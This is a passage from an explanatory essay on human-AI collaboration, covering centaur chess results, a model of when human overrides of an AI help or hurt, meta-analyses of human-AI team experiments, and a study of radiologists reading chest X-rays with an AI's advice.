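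Draws rose from 39 percent in conventional games to 54 percent in centaur games and 77 percent in engine games. The difference in dates probably explains part of the last increase, because the engine games were all from 2014 to 2016, while the centaur games went back to 2005.

In conventional chess, an extra 183 rating points (one standard deviation) made a player about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 points less likely to lose. In centaur games, a player's own rating had no detectable effect on winning. It reduced the risk of losing by 0.01 percent, which Krakowski and colleagues call negligible. That figure appears to be the effect of a single rating point, so 183 points would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, compared with 16 in conventional chess.

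The engine's rating did not predict results either, though a strong engine may still have helped. The engines in the sample had an average rating of 3,155, and several of the best were free, so entrants had similar tools and the small differences between them had little effect on results.

A person's earlier record in computer-assisted chess did predict later results. A record one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing an engine game by 8.4 points. The number of such games a person had played made no difference, but people who had used more different engines lost fewer centaur games. In centaur chess, skill at playing with a computer was unrelated to ordinary playing strength. In engine tournaments, better chess players seemed to do worse, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

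Krakowski and colleagues could trace the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners in their sample. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and those six averaged 1,994, just below the 2,000 that the US Chess Federation requires for its expert title. As strong players left, the average rating of centaur entrants fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014.

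These findings are less certain for engine games than for centaur games. The effect of past record in engine games was estimated from only 122 games, and it was no longer significant in the 74 for which the researchers also knew the engine's rating. A good past record may reflect a faster computer or a better opening library as well as skill, and the statistical controls did not include hardware.

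A more basic limit is that the study's centaurs played other centaurs, so it never compares a centaur with an engine alone. Suppose that everyone who overrides an engine makes its play worse. Someone who spoils one good move per game will still keep beating someone who spoils three, and the analysis will show a lasting human skill that wins games, even though the skill is overriding the engine less often. Krakowski and colleagues conclude that people still matter, and their data support this in the sense that some people do consistently better than others. That may be what a firm competing with other firms needs to know. But the data are compatible with override having a positive, zero or negative value.

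### What took over tactics, plans and openings

Centaur players in 2005 could tell their engines where to look, even though they couldn't calculate better than the engines. Faster computers and better search programs gradually made that guidance less useful. Nickel observed that by 2014 ordinary four-core machines could correctly play many positions, especially endgames, that engines had misplayed with less time and slower hardware. Tablebases, which store perfect play for positions with only a few pieces, also helped the engines.

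The game that Günes failed to win shows that human guidance still had some value in 2014. Zipproth dated the change to around the end of 2015. While extending his opening library, he noticed that, with a few kinds of exception, he could now solve any problematic position, tactical or positional, by calculating more lines.

Long-term planning remained a human job somewhat longer. In 2017 Kaan was still comparing the evaluations of several engines at critical moments and choosing an aggressive move when it agreed with his hunch that an attack would work. Neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from large numbers of games, then replaced this judgement. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing itself and beat Stockfish in laboratory tests. A similar open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero, won the engine world championship in 2019, and a new version of Stockfish with a neural network took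 the title back in 2020. The last important freestyle tournament came before these engines, so its results don't show how a planner like Kaan would do against them.

Opening preparation, which had been so useful to centaurs in the PAL/CSS years, lost value as engines explored the openings themselves. By 2017 Molina had a database of more than half a million server games from the previous year alone. Of the games played in the Marshall Attack, a defence for Black to one of White's main openings, 91 percent had ended in draws. Zipproth said he had found a sound defence for Black in every opening reputed to be difficult. This made it much harder for a centaur to surprise a well-prepared engine and get a winning position, as Flyingfatman had done against Mission Control in 2007.

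### Choosing among engines without a person

Some centaurs also had to decide which engine to trust when several disagreed. This mattered less between 2007 and 2010, when Rybka was far ahead of its rivals, and more again once Stockfish, Houdini and Komodo were close in strength. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, argues that choosing between engines was usually the person's main job. That is too strong, since Dagh Nielsen won the fifth PAL/CSS event using a single engine. But the post is right that programs can now make this choice too.

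In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) built a centaur with no person in it. Maia, a neural network trained only on human games, stood in for the person and played at a rating of about 1900. Its partner, Leela, had learned entirely by playing against itself. Neither was allowed to search ahead. When both chose the same move, the team played it. Otherwise a third program, the manager, chose between their two moves. The researchers tested several managers in 1,000 games each against a version of Stockfish, playing each of 500 openings once as White and once as Black. The first experiment used a version of Leela about as strong as Maia.

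| Who chose the moves | Score per game |
| --- | --- |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Expert manager, looking one half-move ahead | 0.48 |
| Expert manager, best result at greater depth | 0.50 |
| Learned manager | 0.54 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.80 |

The expert manager was a strong version of Stockfish that evaluated both suggested moves and chose the better one. The learned manager received only the position, not the two suggestions, and had to choose between the partners. To train it, the researchers took positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, played the game on from each suggested move, and recorded which continuation did better. They didn't teach it the rules of chess, but it evidently learned something about them, because it later paid more attention to pieces under attack.

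The learned manager's score of 0.54 is worth about 100 Elo points more than Maia's 0.40. The manager also beat the expert, even though the expert would have scored 0.94 if it had played every move itself at its greatest depth. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the expert rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when weaker players had to continue from there. The manager's knowledge of its partners mattered more than the expert's knowledge of chess, which fits what ZackS and Nielsen said about learning their engines' habits.

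The researchers then made Leela stronger and kept Maia the same. At the first of three gaps in strength, both managers still improved on Leela alone, and the expert now did better than the learned manager. At the next two, neither manager improved on Leela. Those teams more closely resemble a person working with a modern engine.

Maia could still contribute even then. The approximate oracle, which played each disagreement forward with full knowledge of the opponent, still beat Leela by a considerable margin while choosing Maia's moves only sparingly. No real player could use this oracle, because it needs to know how the opponent will reply, so its score exaggerates what a practical manager could gain. Still, the result suggests that a much weaker partner can be right at a few important moments. Those moments are hard to recognise, both for a manager and for a person deciding whether to override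 an engine.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy and colleagues used neither a person nor an imitation of one. They started from AlphaZero and combined up to ten systems, each trained to favour a different strategy, so that when one approach got stuck, the program could turn to another. According to the press account that Marginal Revolution quotes, the combined program played better than AlphaZero alone and was also better at puzzles associated with the physicist Roger Penrose, which a program trained to win may fail to interpret.

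Together, the two projects suggest that a centaur could gain from having different kinds of player even if none were human. Shoresh and Loewenstein's evidence is less direct, because Maia learned its style from people, whereas Zahavy and colleagues got their gain entirely from variations on one machine. The projects show that the gain didn't require a person, but neither tested whether adding a person to a diverse group of engines would improve the group's play.

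### From playing to configuring

Most of the work left for people comes before the game. Someone has to choose an engine, adjust its settings, build or select its library of opening moves, install tablebases and find suitable hardware. Krakowski and colleagues argue that human advantage has moved from playing chess to this preparation, and the backgrounds of the tournament winners they studied are consistent with this. But they found no published explanation of exactly how people add value in engine tournaments, possibly because entrants keep their settings secret.

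Preparation decides some games, though often by going wrong. Molina examined one of the few wins in the August 2017 engine tournament, where more than 90 percent of games were drawn. Black's opening library guided the engine as far as move 13, into a position where White had scored almost 82 percent in earlier games. The engine, a recent version of Stockfish, then began to choose its own moves. It still rated the position as level on move 18, but three moves later it put White a pawn and a half ahead. The person who chose the library could have avoided this line by looking up the earlier results.

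The same kind of preparation can prevent errors. Molina had recently drawn a six-piece endgame while his opponent's engine still showed an advantage of nearly a pawn and a half. The opponent had not installed the six-piece tablebases, which would have shown the draw immediately. A person who installs them once improves every later game that reaches such an endgame, without having to watch the games or override any moves.

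During a game, the skill people most often claim to have kept is spotting positions that engines misjudge. The usual examples are blocked positions, where the pawns are locked and neither side can make progress, and fortresses, where the weaker side has an unbreakable defence. An engine may keep reporting a large advantage because it counts the extra pieces, while a person can see that those pieces have no way in. Zipproth listed very closed positions, fortresses and some endgames as exceptions to his claim that calculation could solve everything, but he added on TalkChess that they came up too rarely to matter much.

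He was writing in 2017, three years before Stockfish adopted a neural network, so his list is not a reliable guide to what current engines get wrong. Later work on Penrose's puzzles suggests that a neural network does not remove every blind spot, because AlphaZero alone did worse on them than the combined group did. That improvement came from adding more machines. A person can gain from recognising a fortress today only if the engine still misjudges it and the position arises in a game, and even then the gain is usually a draw instead of a loss.

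## When adding a person helps and when it hurts

Patrik Schoupal concluded in 2017 that people had nothing left to suggest to an engine. A person's overrides can lose their value as an AI improves, even if her skill stays the same. In an invented example, she corrects 40 percent of the AI's errors and spoils 3 percent of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases, she corrects 4 decisions in every 100 and spoils 2.7, so accuracy rises by 1.3 percentage points. If a later version is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, she corrects 0.8 and spoils 2.9, so accuracy falls by 2.1 points.

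The person has not changed, only the AI. If $c$ is the share of errors she corrects and $s$ is the share of correct decisions she spoils, her correcting and spoiling overrides cancel out when the AI's error rate is

$$e^* = \frac{s}{c + s}$$

In this example $e^*$, the crossover point, is 0.03/0.43, or about 7 percent, if all errors are equally harmful and her time costs nothing.

When the AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, she makes the results worse even if she corrects every error, because she also spoils 3 percent of the AI's correct decisions, or about 2.9 percent of all cases. To break even while correcting 40 percent of errors, she could spoil at most about 0.8 percent of correct decisions.

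The same formula applies to the two groups of clinicians discussed earlier. The knee radiologists' habits imply a crossover at an error rate of about 23 percent. Their AI erred in 20 percent of cases, so it already did slightly better alone. The endoscopists' crossover is at about 12 percent, and their AI erred in 27 percent of cases. If the endoscopists kept the same habits, their AI's error rate would have to fall by more than half before the AI did better alone.

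That condition may not hold. After several rounds of improvement, the AI's remaining errors may be in cases that people also find hard, which would lower $c$. People may also override the AI less once they notice that it is nearly always right, which would lower both $c$ and $s$. Predicting which way $c$ and $s$ will move requires some account of what the person and the AI each know.

### Counting the same evidence twice

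*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient using unrelated evidence, the chance rises to 83 percent.

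Now suppose both always react to the same shadow on the X-ray. The second flag then adds nothing, and the chance is still 6.5 percent. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe it is 83 percent. Treating shared evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and earlier researchers had found it in financial decisions and in radiologists' use of AI predictions.

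Amin and colleagues build a model around this mistake. A person and an AI both estimate some unknown quantity, such as how far a disease has progressed. The world contains many small, equally informative cues about it. The person averages the cues she has, and the AI averages the cues it has. Four numbers describe the situation:

- $\tau_0$ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher number means less uncertainty.
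- $\tau_H$ is the precision of the person's own evidence.
- $\tau_A$ is the precision of the AI's evidence, and it rises as the AI improves.
- $\lambda$ is the information overlap, the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

The person sees the AI's estimate and averages it with her own and with the prior knowledge, weighting each by its precision. She knows exactly how good each source is. Her only mistake is to assume that her evidence and the AI's are independent. Writing $T$ for $\tau_0 + \tau_H + \tau_A$, the average squared errors, or losses, are

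$$L_{\text{person}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0 + \tau_H}, \qquad L_{\text{AI}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0 + \tau_A}, \qquad L_{\text{team}} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

The $1/T$ term in the team's loss is the loss she would have if the evidence really were independent. The other term is the added loss from overlap, which arises partly because the AI gives her less new information than she thinks and partly because she counts the shared cues twice.

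Setting the team's loss equal to the AI's gives the automation threshold, which is the crossover point in this model:

$$\tau_{\text{auto}} = m + \sqrt{m^2 + \frac{\tau_H(\tau_0 + \tau_H)}{2\lambda}}, \qquad m = \frac{\tau_H}{4\lambda} - \frac{\tau_0}{2}$$

With $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ both at 1 and an overlap of 0.45, the threshold is about 1.55, so the AI must have about 55 percent more evidence than the person before it does better alone.

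| | $\tau_A = 1$ | $\tau_A = 1.55$ | $\tau_A = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss, person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Loss, AI alone | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.333 |
| Loss, person with AI, correlation neglect | 0.433 | 0.392 | 0.363 |
| Loss, person with AI, perfect use | 0.420 | 0.373 | 0.331 |
| Share of the person's cues that the AI also has | 45% | 70% | 90% |

When the AI is as good as the person, the team clearly beats both. When the AI is twice as precise as the person, the team still beats the person alone by a wide margin, but it does worse than the AI alone.

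### Misuse and absorption

The row for perfect use describes a person who knows exactly how the evidence overlaps and weighs the two estimates accordingly. She never makes the AI's results worse, because she can always give her own estimate no weight. But when $\tau_A$ is 2, she lowers the loss by only about half a percent, from 0.3333 to about 0.3315.

The person's value disappears for two separate reasons. First, she misuses the AI's advice by double counting, which lowers the team's performance by 0.013 when $\tau_A$ is 1 and by 0.031 when it is 2. Second, as the AI gathers more cues from the same sources, it picks up most of the cues that only she used to have, and the most she could add to the AI's own performance falls from 0.080 to 0.002. At the crossover point, the loss from double counting equals the most she could add, at about 0.020. By the time $\tau_A$ reaches 2.2, the AI has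 all her cues, and she adds nothing even if she reasons perfectly.

Training can reduce misuse, but it can't reverse absorption or do much about the cost of the person's time. If that time costs 0.02 per case on the same scale, a perfectly trained person stops being worth keeping at almost exactly the same point as an untrained person who works for free.

Some of the person's information goes to waste because she sees only the AI's final estimate, not the cues behind it. If the two pooled their cues and counted each one once, the loss under the same assumptions would be 0.3226 when $\tau_A$ is 2. That is about 0.011 lower than the loss for the AI alone, an improvement six times as large as the one from using the AI's estimate perfectly. Showing a person which evidence the AI used may therefore help more than teaching her how much weight to give its answer.

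In chess, absorption probably mattered more in the end. A player's suspicion that a sacrifice works adds information only until the engine can search deep enough to check it. The engine also has the full board position, so the player has no evidence that the engine lacks.

As AI improves, a person's lasting advantage is information the AI cannot obtain. Amin and colleagues separate the cues an AI can access, such as historical records and test results, from those it can't, such as some physical observations made in the room. Getting better at using the accessible cues doesn't give the AI the others. On this account, a doctor's most durable contribution is noticing something that isn't in the file, rather than reading the file better. Even this advantage can disappear, because a new sensor or a doctor's note in the record can make the observation accessible to the AI.

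Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This holds only if the AI can reach the threshold, which rises from 1.55 to about 5.7 when the overlap is 0.1 instead of 0.45. If the sources available to the AI contain less evidence than that, it never reaches the threshold and the person remains useful indefinitely.

High overlap has the opposite effect. When overlap is above 0.5, a weak AI makes the person perform worse than she would alone, because it mostly repeats what she already knows and she treats the repetition as confirmation. With an overlap of 0.67 and the other numbers as before, the team is the best choice only while $\tau_A$ is between 0.68 and 1.10. When overlap is above 0.75, the team is never the best choice, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves.

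These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't predict when any real job will reach its crossover point. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real domains to future work. They argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, but their proof assumes that the AI picks up new cues at random from those it can access. A system trained on experts' notes might pick up the experts' cues first.

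### What 106 experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It covers 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It extracts 370 effect sizes from them. Each effect size is a Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The average effect size for teams compared with whichever partner was better alone is the −0.23 mentioned earlier, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07.

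| | Effect sizes | Team against the better partner | Team against the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.30 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.53 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +1.07 |

The last column comes closer to measuring the value of override. On average, the teams did slightly better than the AI alone, though the interval of −0.03 to 0.62 includes zero. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that people make AI worse in general. They made results worse where the AI was the stronger partner, as it was for two thirds of the effect sizes, so the overall average depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. As AI improves, more tasks will move into the group where people made results worse.

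Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That is plausible, but the arithmetic at the start of this section gives the same pattern even if a person's habits never change. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly 98 percent of the variation between effect sizes reflects something other than sampling error. In the 315 decision comparisons that measured accuracy, the team did better than either partner alone 140 times, or 44 percent of the time. A hospital could therefore learn little from the average of −0.23 about how its own doctors would do with its own program.

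### Which tasks gained

Creation tasks, in which people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, had a positive average effect of 0.19. That average is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work combines parts that need a person's insight with routine parts that AI can fill in, so the person and the AI can divide the work. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

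People sometimes did better alone than when they shared the work with an AI. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues (2022), people edited an AI's summaries of posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's unedited summaries and 5.8 for summaries people wrote from scratch.

Among the decision tasks, teams did worst when estimating a number (−0.81) and nearly as badly on yes-or-no questions (−0.53). When they chose among several categories, the average was +0.11, too close to zero to count as a gain. Teams fell far short of the better partner on purely numerical data (−1.08) but roughly matched it on images (+0.07). Overlap might explain this difference, since a person reading a table of figures has nothing the AI lacks, but may notice things in a picture that the AI misses. Nobody measured overlap in these experiments, so this is a guess.

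### Newer AI and the trend over time

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that most of these experiments predate frontier language models and that many used simple classifiers. The 2024 data give some support to this caution. The shortfall was −0.59 for simple models and only −0.02 for deep neural networks, the more advanced systems in the sample.

But old technology can't be the whole explanation, because the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and still finds a shortfall of 0.35. That estimate is based on 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 when eight outliers are left out. In the newer experiments, AI also improved people's own performance most where it was stronger than they were. We would expect this from the Amin model, since a strong AI can help a person more even after she can no longer improve its results.

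The 2024 data show one hopeful trend: teams' average score against the better partner rose from −0.56 in papers published in 2020 to +0.11 in those from the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues wonder whether researchers had begun to design experiments that helped teams perform well. But the teams' lead over people working alone hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, while their score against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to +0.82. The later experiments may have used AI that was weaker relative to the people, which would raise the average without any improvement in teamwork.

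### Thirty trials and no feedback

Experiments may also underrate people by giving them no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) went back to the 74 papers and recorded what participants could have learned from. The typical study had one session, with no practice trials and a median of 30 tasks, and participants never found out whether their answers were right. By comparison, Zackary Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games before he won the 2005 freestyle tournament.

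Only ten of the 74 studies included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. Those conditions averaged +0.12 against the better partner, compared with −0.17 for conditions without feedback. When the AI also explained its answers, the average was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Without feedback, explanations may do little more than persuade people, but people who see the correct answers can learn which explanations to distrust.

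This is a serious objection to treating −0.23 as a fixed fact about people, but weaker evidence that people can reach complementarity. The interval around +0.30 runs from −0.18 to 0.48, and only 24 effect sizes support it. No study varied the feedback while holding everything else constant, so studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

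In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data, participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had informative signals to learn from. That reduces overrides that make the answer worse and closes the gap with the AI. But a person who learns to defer on every case only matches the AI, and costs more. To beat it, she has to learn which of its answers to reject, and that requires information the AI lacks or has used badly. Schoupal had ten years of practice and immediate feedback from every game, and he still reached a point where he had nothing to add.

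Many workplaces would also struggle to provide the feedback. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. A doctor may not find out for months whether a tumour was there, and may never find out about a patient who goes elsewhere.

### Whether laboratory results carry over

In the 2024 analysis, teams with crowdworkers, who are paid a little for each online task, scored −0.29 and other teams −0.14, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared experts with non-experts, and both averaged −0.23. These results give little support to the common complaint that experiments on crowdworkers tell us nothing about professionals. However, the 2026 update found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people, which is some reason to expect better results from people who care about the outcome.

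The tasks may be a bigger problem than the participants. To make the comparison fair, experimenters usually give the person and the AI the same file, which removes whatever the person would have learned by talking to the patient. In the Amin model, this raises the overlap and lowers the crossover point. Most studies also score only average performance, so a person gets no extra credit for preventing a few rare but disastrous errors.

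Even a good field measurement can become outdated. Ferrario and colleagues point out that researchers know little about whether complementarity lasts when the AI is updated or people's habits change. They add that an average can hide groups of cases in which the team does worse. A hospital that finds a gain this year has measured one version of the program with one set of doctors, so it needs to measure again when either changes.

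### Moving the crossover point

Amin and colleagues expect that training, or an interface that separates new information from what the person already knows, would raise the automation threshold. This must happen in their model, where less double counting always helps the team, but they have not tested it on people. Explanations and confidence scores, the interface features researchers have tried most often, made no significant difference to complementarity in the 2024 meta-analysis.

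*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) suggests why general advice on how to combine two opinions so often disappoints. It considers yes-or-no decisions in which each partner gives a well-calibrated probability, so that events rated 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. It proves that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a decision, such as "go with whoever is more confident", will sometimes do worse than the less accurate partner, unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner. The theorem does not show how often this happens in practice, but it does show that combining the probabilities safely requires knowing how the two partners' errors are related.

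Peng and colleagues find one arrangement that does come with guarantees, in which one partner corrects only the other's obvious errors. Suppose the invented reviewer from the start of this section now overrides only when she is sure, so that she corrects just 15 percent of errors but spoils only 0.2 percent of correct decisions. With an AI that errs 10 percent of the time, she still adds 1.3 points. With one that errs 2 percent of the time, she adds 0.1 points, whereas before she subtracted 2.1. The AI error rate below which she does more harm than good falls from 7 percent to about 1.3 percent.

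She has given up more than half of her corrections, and the strategy works only while the AI still makes obvious errors, which developers may well fix first. It also depends on her being right when she is sure, and the colonoscopy and knee figures don't show how sure those doctors were.

Another option is to divide the work in advance, so that the person doesn't review everything. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to classify images and to predict how a person would classify them. It kept the images on which it was more confident than it expected the person to be and sent her the rest. Together they were 84 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for the AI and 67 percent for people alone. The person can't wrongly override answers she never sees, so as such an AI improves, her contribution should shrink towards zero instead of turning negative. The drawback is that nobody catches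 the AI's confident errors.

Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in this way, too few for a reliable average. The 2026 update found better results where people and generative AI split a task, but its analysis was exploratory and tested many factors without correcting for multiple comparisons. Margondai and colleagues similarly want people to move from producing work to specifying and verifying it. But a person who verifies an AI's answers and changes the ones she dislikes is still overriding them, so she has a crossover point too.

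In a third experiment, people could give the AI information but could not override it. Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists review an AI's analysis of a patient and tell it which features to reconsider. The AI then made the assessment. It was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent without the therapists' input and 75 percent for the therapists alone.

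## Radiologists and image-reading AI

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He was predicting the kind of crossover chess engines had reached. The prediction seemed plausible because much of a radiologist's work is classifying images.

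Ten years later, the number of radiologists is growing steadily, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*. In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected an AI and a radiologist to read most scans together.

Employment figures are weak evidence of whether software reads images better than radiologists do. A hospital with more scans every year may hire more radiologists even if their overrides make the software's readings worse. Hinton's newer forecast is, in effect, that radiologists will become centaurs, but that arrangement worked badly in the largest experiment on it.

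### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. About 60 percent had used AI tools before. The study's AI, CheXpert, was a 2019 neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding but had no access to the patient's history.

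The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, with both, or with neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each finding, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

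The researchers used three designs because each had a weakness. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 different patients, 15 under each of the four conditions. In the second, the 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the AI's earlier answers. In the third, another 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The results were similar in all three.

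Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York set the reference answers by reading every case with its history. A finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50 percent. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. A radiologist's error is the difference between her probability and the experts' verdict, so a 30 percent probability for a patient without the finding is an error of 0.30.

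| What the radiologist saw | Average error | Time per patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray only | 0.226 | 154 seconds |
| X-ray and AI | 0.229 | 160 seconds |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 | 162 seconds |
| X-ray, AI and history | 0.221 | 167 seconds |

Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent. Seeing the AI's predictions made no detectable difference to their average error and slowed them slightly, even though it moved their probability estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's.

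The researchers could score CheXpert's own probabilities on the same patients, so the experiment in effect had an AI-alone arm. Given one patient with a finding and one without, CheXpert gave the higher probability to the right patient 85 percent of the time. It outperformed 78 percent of the radiologists on this measure. Statistically combining the AI's probability with the radiologist's own raised the rate from 85 to 88 percent. The radiologists and the AI therefore each had useful information the other lacked, but showing radiologists the AI's answer did not produce the gain.

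CheXpert's lead over the radiologists depends on whose assessments are treated as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of the other participants instead of the Mount Sinai experts' assessments, CheXpert beat only 43 percent of the radiologists. That standard favours people because it rewards them for agreeing with their colleagues. But the Mount Sinai standard also consists of radiologists' opinions, so CheXpert would be marked wrong for spotting something that all five experts had missed. CheXpert also had an advantage because the images came from Stanford, where it had been developed.

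The finding that AI advice didn't help is more robust. On six other measures of error, the effect of the advice ranged from reducing error by 0.006 to increasing it by 0.019. Paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read these patients' scans.

### Why good advice didn't help

The average effect is zero because gains in some cases cancel out losses in others. AI advice reduced error when CheXpert gave a finding a probability near zero, and increased error when the probability was intermediate. The advice also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who had been confident, usually correctly, that there was nothing to find.

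Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist revises her opinion. If $q$ is her probability before she sees the AI's answer and $p$ is her probability afterwards, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b \cdot E_{\text{AI}} + d \cdot \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

$E_{\text{AI}}$ is the strength of the AI's evidence, also on a logarithmic scale. A perfect reasoner would have $b = d = 1$ and would count in $E_{\text{AI}}$ only what the AI added to what she had already seen. In the best-fitting model, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. In that model they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, which is the correlation neglect described earlier.

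These two mistakes can have opposite effects. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 20 percent likely, and the AI gives a score that is four times as common in patients with the finding as in patients without it. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, she should move to 50 percent. With the estimated weights, she moves only to about 30 percent. But if the AI's score is based on the same shadow she has already noticed, it adds no information and she should stay at 20 percent, so moving to 30 is an overreaction even though she gives the AI too little weight.

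The researchers could check this explanation case by case in the two designs where the same radiologist read each patient with and without AI. In 25 percent of readings, the model predicted that the advice would help, and the error fell by 0.095. In another 22.5 percent, it predicted that radiologists would move in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. In the remaining readings, where the model made no firm prediction, the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these changes add up to almost zero. Perfect use of the AI would have cut the average error by roughly 0.077, about a third.

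Radiologists lowered their suspicions when CheXpert rated disease as very unlikely. Agarwal and colleagues therefore rejected a version of one alternative explanation, that radiologists fear lawsuits and so raise their suspicions when the AI gives a high probability of disease but never lower them when it gives a low one.

A hospital would also struggle to identify the radiologists who benefit from AI. About 48 percent of those in the experiment did better on average with it, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy tended to gain more, which suggests that feedback on their past readings might help.

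AI advice may also make radiologists worse at using information that only they have. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports an experiment that also varied access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When radiologists also saw AI predictions, that relationship reversed. Agarwal and colleagues found no such interaction on average, but an average could miss a shift from the cases where history matters to those where it doesn't.

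### Sending each case to one reader

The radiologists did worse with the AI's advice on some X-rays and better on others, so a hospital could use the AI's score to decide who reads each one. When CheXpert gave a finding a probability near zero, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its answer. When it gave an intermediate probability on X-rays from the same set, the radiologists did better than CheXpert, and better still if they couldn't see its answer.

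Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best assignment for cloudy areas in the lungs. For each AI score, they chose the AI, the radiologist or the radiologist with AI, whichever had the lowest value of

$$m \cdot \text{loss} + \text{cost of the radiologist's time}$$

Here a missed finding adds 1 to the loss and a false alarm adds about one half, the ratio implied by the radiologists' decisions. The dollar cost of a missed finding is $m$, and a radiologist's time costs \$10 per patient, about what the researchers paid.

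Involving a radiologist pays only if she reduces the loss per patient by more than $10/m$, where $m$ is the cost of a missed finding in dollars. If a miss costs \$100, she would have to prevent the equivalent of ten misses per 100 patients. Radiologists working without AI had a total loss of only about 12.4 per 100, which left little room for a reduction that large, so the best design gave almost every case to the AI. As the cost of a miss rises, the best design gives more cases to radiologists, but even at very high costs it gives about half to the AI. It has radiologists read most of their cases without seeing the AI's answer.

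Compared with having a radiologist read everything, the most accurate version of this design reduced the loss and saved \$4.90 per patient. The design avoids harmful overrides where the AI is strong and keeps the radiologist's contribution where the AI is weak.

This recommendation depends on radiologists combining the two sources of evidence incorrectly. If they combined them correctly, the best design would show them the AI's answer in many more cases. The recommendation also treats each finding separately, whereas a radiologist looking for cloudy lungs may notice a broken rib on the same X-ray. All the calculations use past cases, which the radiologists read without knowing that the AI had taken the easy ones. A radiologist who receives only difficult X-rays might expect disease more often and change how she reads them.

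In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tried to allow for that kind of reaction. They used online fact-checking rather than radiology because ordinary people can do it and the right answers are known. Participants read a statement and saw the AI's probability that it was true. They could then search the web before giving their own probability.

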